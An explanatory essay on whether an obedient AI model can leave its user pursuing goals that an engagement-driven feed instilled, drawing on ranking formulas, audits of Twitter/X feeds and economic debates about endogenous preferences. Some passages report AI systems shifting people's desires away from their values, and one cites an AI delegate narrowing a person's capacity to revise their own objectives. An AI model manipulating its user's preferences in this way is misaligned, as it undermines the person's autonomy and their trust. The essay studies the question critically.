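# Whose goals a user pursues when feeds shape desires and AI assistants fulfil them

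## The question, a worked case and the basic terms

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items from a very large stock and uses those predictions to choose the few that the user will see. The ranked stream it produces is a feed. An AI assistant is a system that advises a user or acts for them, for example by searching, buying, booking or writing. Feeds may influence what people want, and assistants help people get what they want. This raises the question of whether an assistant that does exactly what its user asks can still leave the user pursuing a goal that another party supplied.

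In an invented case, a woman watches two videos about beach resorts one evening. Her feed then shows her more of them because travel companies pay well for advertising. Six weeks later she wants a 3,000-dollar resort holiday, a sort of trip she had never thought of taking. She asks her AI assistant to find the best price, and it compares offers and books the cheapest. Nobody has lied to her, and the assistant has done what she asked.

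A *preference* is a ranking of options. She now ranks the resort above a week of camping. A *desire* is a want for one thing, here the holiday. A *goal* is a desire that a person has decided to work toward, as she does when she sets the money aside and instructs the assistant. The platform observes none of these directly, but it records *engagement*, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. From this it can derive a *revealed preference*, which is a preference inferred from what a person chooses or clicks rather than from what they say or think on reflection.

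### The argument in numbered premises

1. An assistant fulfils the desires its user has when it acts. This describes a design choice, and developers could choose otherwise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether a system should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences, and they find faults in all eight of the answers they compare.
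2. Some of those desires came about through a system that selects content for another party's end. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a common pattern that AI systems take part in shaping what people come to want. The stronger evidence would come from experiments in which researchers alter a feed and then measure what its users want. Theoretical work on when training gives a system an incentive to change its users also bears on this premise.
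3. Acting on such a desire advances the other party's end. Facts about who earns money from the action decide this, and they matter most where a seller also pays the assistant's provider.
4. A goal that arose in this way can fail to be the person's own. Here the support has to come mainly from philosophical accounts of what makes a goal one's own. Measurements of how strongly people feel that a goal is theirs are relevant but cannot settle it.

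Therefore an obedient assistant can leave its user pursuing someone else's goal.

The conclusion is only that this *can* happen, so one real case in which all four premises are true of the same desire would establish it. How often it happens is much harder to determine and depends mainly on how much feeds change what people want.

### How a feed chooses what to show

Platforms keep most details of their systems private, but the general design is well known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages:

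- **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, or flag them for a lower rank later on.
- **Candidate selection.** A cheap, rough model cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest this user.
- **Ranking.** A larger model gives each candidate a number for the value of showing it to this user now, and the system sorts the candidates by that number.
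- **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the list as a whole, usually for variety. Instagram's Explore view, for instance, applies a penalty to successive posts from the same author.

The woman's two videos affect candidate selection and ranking. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who says that most social media systems try to predict how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post. After she watches two resort videos, the users who count as similar to her include more people who watch many such videos.

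Brown also reproduces, from Thorburn and colleagues, a simplified version of the scoring formula. "Pr" stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is the time the user spends looking at the item:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The calculation below uses invented predictions to score a resort video and, for comparison, a post by one of the woman's friends. The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, so the calculation uses minutes.

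| Term | Weight | Resort video: prediction | Resort video: points | Friend's post: prediction | Friend's post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
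| Clickbait | −10 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **1.55** | | **1.40** |

The resort video ranks first, although she is less likely to like it or comment on it. Most of its points come from viewing time. If her predicted viewing time were three seconds shorter, at 0.45 minutes, the video's score would fall to 1.35 and her friend's post would rank first.

Real systems have more terms, but the structure has lasted. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this the first such release by a major social media platform. Twitter is now X, and X (2026) describes its For You feed in much the same way. A neural network uses the user's engagement history to predict the probability of each of fifteen actions, and a post's score is the sum of each probability times its weight. Blocking,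 muting and reporting carry negative weights.

No real platform ranks posts by engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues note. Writing in Lawfare, a group with long experience inside large platforms, several of them at Instagram, point out that ranking also draws on how recent posts are and how users answer surveys. Operators express their priorities through the weight they give each signal. They can favour watch time, as YouTube does, or have an algorithm set the weights to raise an overall metric such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

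The invented case assumes that the platform shows extra travel videos because of travel advertising. The published descriptions do not show a platform choosing videos for this reason. According to Thorburn and colleagues, a different recommender system selects the ads, and the platform may then mix them in with the ranked posts. X also has a separate module for placing ads, and the fifteen actions it predicts do not include advertising revenue.

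Two models from computer science show how the link could still arise. In *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds*, Zhang, Sarpe and Gionis (2025) study feeds in which an ad can appear only after a relevant post. They take the sequence of posts as given. But an operator who could also choose the posts would have a reason to choose travel videos, since each one makes room for a travel ad.

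*MIRT* (2026) goes further and models a platform that ranks ads and ordinary posts together. A click on an ad adds the advertiser's bid to the feed's total value, engagement with a post adds that post's value to the platform, and an ad's click rate depends partly on the content around it. Suppose a resort bids 2 dollars per click, and its ad draws one click per hundred showings among cooking videos but two among travel videos. Each showing is then worth 2 cents among cooking videos and 4 cents among travel videos. If the posts are otherwise equally valuable, the feed with the highest total surrounds the ad with travel videos, even if nobody at the platform decided that this woman should take a holiday. These are models of what a platform could do, so this part of the case remains an assumption.

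### How developers train an assistant and how it acts

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. Developers start from a language model, a system trained on a lot of text to predict the next word, which has no task of its own. They then collect people's ratings of sample responses and use these to train a second model, the reward model, which scores how good any response is. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. To let it act, they connect it to tools such as web search, a calendar or a calculator. To book a restaurant, for example, the assistant would ask about cuisine, place and time, check the user's calendar, search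 the web, offer some options and fill in the restaurant's booking form, and it would book the holiday in the same way.

The ratings usually come from crowdsourced workers, not from the person the assistant will later serve. The assistant gets information about the woman's own wants from what she tells it and from any data about her it can access. As Gabriel and colleagues describe them, neither the training nor the tool use includes a check on where a user's wish came from.

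Assistants already do much of this work. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) describe agents that browse, compare, negotiate and complete transactions for their users. They expect agents to help narrow the options in entertainment, art and other subjective or high-stakes choices, while people remain the final judges. The holiday case fits this division fairly well, since she chose the resort holiday herself and left the price and the paperwork to the assistant.

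The feed and the assistant also differ in whom they are supposed to serve. A system's *principal* is the party it acts for. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell note in *What are you optimizing for?* that most real recommender systems have to trade off the interests of users, of producers or sellers, and of the operator. An assistant's principal is the user, unless the assistant has a sponsor. When a feed serving these mixed interests has shaped a user's wish, the assistant receives that wish simply as an instruction from the user.

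### Four questions about "someone else's goal"

A goal can fail to be a person's own without belonging to anyone else. The resort's owner wants a sale and doesn't particularly want this woman to lie beside a pool. The phrase "someone else's goal" combines four questions that can have different answers: where the goal came from, who benefits from it, who controls it and whether the person endorses it.

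*Origin* concerns who or what caused the goal. The test is whether she would have wanted this holiday by the sixth week if her feed had not responded to those two videos. In the invented case she would not have, so the feed is a large part of the cause, along with her own choice to watch. With a real person, nobody can observe how the six weeks would have gone without the feed's response, so experiments with comparison groups matter a great deal here. But an outside origin is not enough to make a goal foreign to someone. Brown observes that people choose neighbourhoods, universities and careers on the recommendation of others, and that this often seems quite rational. The feed is distinctive because it helps to produce the wants by which its operator then judges its success. Economists call such preferences *endogenous*.

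The platform was the first to *benefit*. It sold her attention to advertisers for six weeks, and it would have kept that money even if she had stayed at home. She may benefit too, if the holiday is a good one. The advertiser's gain is less certain, because the assistant searched for the lowest price and may have sent her 3,000 dollars to a rival that never advertised. If so, her booking advances the goals of the travel trade in general, and those of the platform only indirectly, since bookings keep travel companies buying ads. This weakens the claim that acting on the desire serves the other party. Profiting from a desire also doesn't make it one's own, just as a customer's hunger doesn't become the baker's because the baker profits from it.

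*Control* here means the ability to redirect the goal. The operator could have changed what she saw at any time by altering a weight. She had less influence over her feed. On X, for example, a user can mute or block an account, and the system counts a predicted mute or block against a post. These tools help only users who notice that their feed has changed. She could also have dropped the plan at any time before the booking, and the assistant could have checked with her before it paid, as Gabriel and colleagues recommend for actions that a user may not expect. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a more serious loss of control, in which an AI delegate acts on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it. Booking one holiday does not narrow her capacity in this way. The operator controlled the supply of videos, but she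 could still decide whether to act on the wish.

*Endorsement* means that she would keep the goal if she knew how it arose. The case leaves open whether she would. If told about the advertising, she might not mind, and be glad to have found out about the place. Or she might remember that she had been saving for a training course and wish she had never started to want the holiday. That wish would be a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Asking her before she learned about the advertising would not help much. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that when recommender systems draw a person's desires away from their deeper values, the change feels to that person like an authentic shift in preference. In either version, she would probably have said on the day of the booking that the holiday was her own idea.

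## What people click on and what they want

The usual defence of a feed is that its users keep opening it and watch, like and share what it offers, so it must be giving them what they want. This is an argument from revealed preference. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, economists have tended to trust choices more than survey answers, which may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect what respondents think a researcher hopes to hear. In support of the argument, randomised experiments at Twitter showed that people spent more time on the platform with a ranked feed than with a chronological one. Studies of YouTube also found that viewers often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that they were looking for such material, though many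 people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

Personalisation also saves people effort. In Harvard University's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, a collection of faculty views, the law professor Cass Sunstein says he is grateful when an algorithm tells him about a new book in his field and spares him posts about hockey. He objects only when an algorithm exploits people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. A platform that set aside its users' choices would have to rely on its own judgement of what is good for them.

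### Why a choice is weak evidence of a want

In the 1970s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised the classic objection to treating people's choices as proof of what serves them best. He argued that a choice does not reveal the reason behind it, and that people choose for many reasons besides their own benefit. For example, someone may keep a promise even though she expects to be worse off for it.

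A person can finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a person who reads everything about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep showing them material about the illness. A platform can reduce this problem by recording more kinds of behaviour, but only if the added signals differ depending on the user's reasons.

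*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) makes a broader criticism of how researchers justify recommender systems. Researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating users' preferences and then recommending items that are good for them. This amounts to a moral justification, since it judges a system by its users' welfare and measures that welfare by how well the system satisfies their preferences. The justification has to link choice to preference, and preference to welfare. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories which behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

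In the holiday case, the first link could hold while the second fails, because the woman's clicks may be accurate evidence that she now prefers the resort to camping, yet she may still be worse off for going. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the present justification is defective. They leave open whether a feed could be justified by what it does for its users, and they sketch a research programme that would supply the missing theory.

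### Two selves with one viewing history

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how users' choices can differ from what they want, even when a platform means well. In their opening example, a guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, and the host refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach. The platform in their model is in the host's position. It tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

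Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform in the first place, and it takes into account what the impulsive self will do there. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
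- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. In the second it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on and each further item costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives the averages for a user who visits:

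Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to invented values, with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, viewing goes up by 40 per cent and the user's considered benefit falls by 40 per cent. A platform that measures only viewing would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quits, or goes "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues call it. Better content could produce the same rise in viewing. If *p* stays at 0 and the platform finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.93, the user also views 14 items but gains 14 from them. The platform cannot distinguish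 the two cases by session length.

Appealing to the impulsive self isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to stop consuming may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 2 toward 3. The considered benefit then rises from 10, peaks at nearly 15 when *p* is about 0.68, and falls to zero only when *p* reaches about 0.95. Until *p* reaches about 0.68, a platform that pursues engagement also serves its users.

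The harm in this model comes from a mistake about users, so a change of motive would not remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser plugin that uses a person's activity to re-rank their feed on their behalf. Without further information, the plugin would also favour whatever holds attention. An assistant that learned its user's tastes from their browsing history would have the same problem.

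It matters whose benefit the formula counts. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt the perspective that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Harry Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires offers one philosophical reason for doing so. A critic could answer that a person may want an evening of silly videos as sincerely as an early night. The model also assumes that content does not change what either self wants, so it describes only a platform that misreads its users. Whether feeds also change what users want needs separate evidence.

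### Why recommending only worthwhile items can fail

If clicks are a poor guide to what users want, a platform might instead recommend whatever is best for them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation* why this often fails. One of them rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

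In their model, every option has an *enrichment* value, which is what the user truly wants to get from it, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest weighted mix of the two, and they can always do something off the platform instead. The table gives invented values for a user who weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
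|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 7 | 6.50 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6.00 |
| Exam revision | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

A user who would otherwise gamble ignores the lecture and gains nothing from the recommendation. The science show scores higher than gambling, so this user watches it and gains 5. But the science show harms a student who ought to be revising, because it replaces an activity worth 9 with one worth 5. The platform does better to recommend the lecture to the student, because the student will turn it down and go back to revising.

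Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information about users and items, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting both the chance that the user picks it and the value of what the user would do instead. The strategy did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings in both of their tests, one on 1,000 simulated users and the other on simulated choices built from real film ratings. No live users were involved, and the simulated ones behaved as the model assumes, so the results don't show whether the model is right about people. Anwar and colleagues also say that the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

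One of their results supports the defenders of engagement. When a platform's items were more worthwhile than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings or by enrichment alone, because it kept users away from something worse.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In these models, engagement and considered wants can diverge. Milli and colleagues looked for this divergence on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States who followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. People choose whom to follow, so this chronological list controls for part of what they deliberately asked for. Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random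 order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, and they described the emotions in the tweet and the emotions it made them feel.

In the preprint of the audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report the differences in standard deviations, which measure them relative to how much the tweets usually vary. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and they made participants think worse of those opponents, by 0.17.

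Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected over those in a list of recent posts. This counts against the revealed-preference defence, because a ranking that captured what people want should have done better. The result covers only political tweets, so it does not show that users disliked the ranked feed as a whole. Readers reported more happiness from the ranked tweets, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

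The researchers then built a third timeline for each participant from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the participant's political views, so a platform that ranked this way could strengthen people's existing opinions. This part of the audit was exploratory, and the researchers could only reorder tweets from the first two timelines. Nobody used the third timeline as a daily feed, so its effect on people over time is unknown.

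A newer audit suggests why what people engage with can differ from what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in late 2024, comparing each user's stated values, such as tradition or care for others, with the values expressed by posts in their feed. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from followed accounts matched users' values at 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts scored −0.15, so on average the algorithm favoured content that conflicted with users' stated values.

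Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, but posts they replied to did not, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People sometimes reply to argue, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and then receive more of them. They call for causal tests, since their data on participants' own engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch between the ranking and users' values was also much larger for Democrats, and in a second study the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly.

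If likes and reposts track people's values, revealed preference is partly defensible, because some of the fault lies in the ranking weights, which an operator could change. Platforms already use survey answers in ranking to some extent, though Milli and colleagues consider this use minimal. They report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers can help retain users. A field experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) suggests that platforms could change their rankings further. Researchers designed a feed that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

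### Whether users can steer a feed

People who dislike what they see in their feeds can respond by changing how they behave. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reviews interview studies and a large experiment indicating that users consider their future recommendations when they like, comment and watch. For example, a fan of a niche subject may watch more of it than they feel like watching so that it stays in their feed. In the paper's own online survey of 100 people, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what other users would see.

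This evidence shows that users have some power, but it also weakens the defence it is supposed to support. If someone watches a video to get more like it next week, their choice doesn't show how much they enjoy it now. As people get better at training their feeds, their clicks become a less direct measure of what they want.

Training a feed also takes effort and foresight, and Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much. His model, like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, divides the user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. To teach the algorithm, the listener has to skip the singer's songs and give up some pleasure now for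 better recommendations later. When other listeners' habits already push the algorithm toward the singer, this sacrifice pays only for someone who plans far enough ahead. The number of recommendations they have to look ahead must be greater than

(value of calm music) / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8, the threshold is 5 recommendations. If the singer is worth 9, the threshold rises to 10, because a smaller improvement takes more recommendations to make up for what the listener loses by skipping. Listeners who don't look that far ahead play everything they are offered, and the algorithm keeps optimizing for its own objective.

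A button for showing disinterest makes the task easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the singer is worth 8, the singer's songs hold the listener's attention for twice as long as calm ones, and pressing the button lowers the listener's payoff by 1, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each kind of content is to them and that the algorithm can work out their strategy, so they avoid the trial and error of a real feed.

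Users can also protect themselves by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who cut back whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began, and show that this can limit the drift. This works only for users who notice that they have changed, and the woman in the holiday case had no reason to notice.

### Feed controls and opt-out laws

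Explicit controls could spare users much of this work. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls for Facebook that let people describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but Facebook combines the instructions with the signals it already has. Trattner describes tools on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram lets users adjust topics across its main feeds or reset their recommendations, though after a reset the system starts learning from their behaviour again. TikTok offers keyword filters and topic settings, but tells users that the topic settings do not remove a subject entirely.

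Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. The woman might tell Facebook to stop recommending resorts and then, a week later, watch a resort video to the end. If the system treats her instruction as one more signal, a few such viewings could outweigh it. In the two-selves model, her impulsive self would have overruled her reflective self. But later behaviour is not always a lapse, since people do change their minds. Trattner proposes keeping an explicit pause or removal in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while letting the system adapt a milder request to "show less". He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead.

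It is still unclear how well the new controls work. Trattner proposes to test whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. Earlier studies that Milli and colleagues cite give some reason for doubt, since they found that users often struggle to bring their recommendations into line with their stated preferences even when they have controls.

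European law already gives users a way to avoid the problem. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Neither article gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms comply with the Act. Another law, the Digital Fairness Act, was still in preparation in November 2026.

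Australia has proposed a law that would let users opt out of recommendation algorithms. According to Harvard University, the law aims to protect children online and give people more control over what they see.

The Twitter audit gives a rough idea of what an opt-out might achieve, since its chronological list used no profile of the user's behaviour. That list contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one. A feed without profiling can't misjudge what users want from their behaviour, but they lose the useful recommendations along with the unwanted ones. An opt-out also helps only the people who take it. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested how consumers choose between algorithms in an experiment and concluded that using such choice to curb abuse by platforms "is not straightforward". He thinks platforms might still be able to sell better recommendations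 for a fee.

Some writers expect language models to solve the problem by letting people say what they want. In Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025), Dan Shipper compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an omelette and the waiter brings cake because he saw the customer looking at it. Shipper argues that a language model would take the order as spoken. Facebook's new controls fall short of this, since a language model interprets the request and the system then weighs it against other signals. In Shipper's story, the diner's menu also changes during the meal until it lists only cake. He does not pursue the difficulty this raises, which is that a customer who had only ever seen that menu might ask for cake, and a waiter who followed spoken orders would bring it.

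## Preferences that depend on what is offered

If a diner cuts its menu down to cake and its customers come to want cake as a result, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the menu is good.

Economists call a quantity *endogenous* when it depends on the system under study and *exogenous* when it comes from outside. A person's preferences are endogenous to a feed if at least two of the possible feeds would lead her to rank things differently, and exogenous otherwise. New information can also change how she ranks things, but that change is easier to assess because she can judge it by aims she already had. For example, a listener who learns that a distant concert is free may now want to go.

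The distinction matters because economists usually judge a policy by whether it improves people's lives according to their own preferences (Woodford 2017, *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*). The neoclassical version of this approach also assumes that preferences are stable and do not depend on context (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2015, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*). If the policy changes people's preferences, "their own preferences" could mean the earlier or the later ones, and the approach has no rule for choosing between them.

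### A listener and two feeds

Suppose a listener rates jazz 6 and pop 5. A jazz-only feed does not change those ratings, but a pop-only feed gradually changes both.

| | Jazz | Pop |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 |
| After the jazz-only feed | 6 | 5 |
| After the pop-only feed | 2 | 9 |

A platform that measures success by how much she likes what it plays would record 6 for the jazz feed and 9 for the pop feed, a gain of 3. That gain can be split in two ways:

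9 − 6 = (5 − 6) + (9 − 5) = −1 + 4

9 − 6 = (9 − 2) + (2 − 6) = 7 − 4

The first bracket in each line shows what she gains from hearing pop instead of jazz while her tastes stay fixed, and the second shows the effect of her tastes changing. The pop feed is slightly worse for her by her original tastes, and the whole gain comes from the change in her ratings, but it is far better for her by her later tastes. The platform's figure is 3 in both cases.

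A survey would not reveal a problem either. She would choose jazz after the jazz feed and pop after the pop feed, so she would approve of whichever feed she had been given. To say which feed is better, someone has to compare the 9 with the 6. Neither set of tastes provides a standard for that comparison, because each ranks kinds of music, not the kinds of listener she could become.

One possible standard is pleasure. If both numbers measure pleasure on the same scale, the pop feed is better by this standard, but using pleasure instead of preference needs its own defence. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) conclude from a laboratory experiment and surveys about economic decisions that happiness and satisfaction are not enough to determine how well off a person is. They also find that methods based on revealed preference mismeasure welfare, because preferences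 depend on the set of options.

Another possible standard is what the listener wants her own tastes to be. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that AI research should take account of such wishes, and of people's preferences about how their preferences form. If she wants to remain a jazz lover, that wish counts against the pop feed. But the feed might change the wish too, and the same problem would then apply to it.

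In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a preference ranking contains no information about where it came from, so a taste acquired under pressure looks the same as any other. Some economists try to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction, and others by correcting preferences for biases. Edelman and colleagues argue that every such fix relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, for example about which conditions disqualify a choice.

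### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Economists argued about this problem long before feeds existed. In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith questioned the belief that rich countries urgently need to produce more. Common sense suggests that people buy the most important things first, so their remaining wants matter less. Economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. They said that a man who once gained a dry roof and now gains cable television has changed, and that there is no standard for comparing his two satisfactions. The listener's 6 and her 9 lack a common standard in the same way. Galbraith conceded that he could not refute the economists on this point, so he attacked a different part of their argument.

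Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or chamber pots. Helping him get these things would be admirable, however odd they were. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying his passions stirred the demons up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith objected to justifying production by the wants it satisfies when production also creates those wants, not to wants with strange or frivolous origins.

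Galbraith called this dependence of wants on production the *dependence effect*, and he thought it worked in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours buy, and producers create wants directly through advertising. A later edition of the book puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars, though he did not attribute all of it to creating wants. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that higher production makes people better off, because people would also have more wants to satisfy.

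Galbraith also made the stronger claim that wants are not very urgent if advertising can create them. He said a hungry man does not need to be told that he needs food. But one of his own examples counts against this. He describes a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need beds as urgently as any other patients, though the doctor can't claim credit for meeting a need he created.

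The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people have most of their wants only because others provide the things they want. He thought the only innate wants were probably those for food, shelter and sex. But it does not follow, he argued, that the other wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before there was any, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy it. If a want had to arise independently of supply to matter, novels and music would have little value.

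Hayek also objected that saying wants "depend on" production wrongly suggests that producers determine them. Producers try to, he argued, but each is only one influence among many. Rivals draw consumers toward other products, and consumers can still choose among all the offers. Even if each person were exposed to only one producer, he thought, the example of other people would soon offset the harm. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

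Hayek's argument defeats Galbraith's stronger claim. The listener's new taste for pop may matter as much as her old taste for jazz, which she also learned from somewhere. But he does not show that satisfying a created want is evidence in favour of whoever created it, and his own example suggests otherwise. A school that teaches children to love novels can't justify the lessons by saying they met a demand for novels. It has to argue that loving novels makes life better. Galbraith's weaker claim therefore still holds, so the listener's rating of 9 does not by itself count in favour of the pop feed. That claim leaves open whether she is better or worse off.

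### How economic models treat changing tastes

Economists have since built several models of how tastes change. Robert Pollak's 1970 model of *habit formation* explains why people may demand more of a good without being better off. In the model, people treat some amount of each good as necessary, and that amount rises with what they consumed in the previous period. They get satisfaction only from what they consume beyond it.

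Suppose the listener at first needs one hour of pop a week, and each hour she hears adds half an hour to the next week's need. After a week with eight hours of pop, she needs five. Another eight hours then exceeds her need by only three hours, whereas the first eight exceeded it by seven. Yet an extra hour is now worth more to her, so she asks for more pop. A rating of 9 could therefore reflect a stronger craving, and a platform would need to know more before treating it as an improvement in her life.

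Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in work that began in 1971, looked for a ranking that would hold across changes of taste. He counted one outcome as better than another if a person could move from the second to the first through a series of steps, each an improvement by their tastes at the time. This test cannot rank the two feeds for the listener, because moving from jazz to pop takes her from 6 to 5 by her tastes at the time, and moving back takes her from 9 to 2. The result could also depend on the selection of songs. If the platform had some pop songs that she rated 7 from the start, switching to those would count as an improvement, and it could change her tastes in the same way. Pollak doubted that such a long-run ranking could serve as a measure of welfare.

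Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain such cases without any change of taste. In their theory, people use recordings and concert tickets, together with their time and skill, to produce what they actually want, such as music appreciation. Listening builds up skill, which Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital", so a practised listener gets more appreciation from each hour even though their taste for it stays the same.

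If the listener's ratings are read as units of appreciation per hour, and an hour of her time is worth 18 dollars, a unit initially costs her 3 dollars with jazz and 3.60 dollars with pop. After the pop feed, a unit costs 9 dollars with jazz, because she is out of practice, and 2 dollars with pop. She now chooses pop for the same reason she would choose a cheaper shop. The full formula also subtracts the value of the time today's listening will save her later, so a far-sighted listener would treat her first hours of pop partly as an investment.

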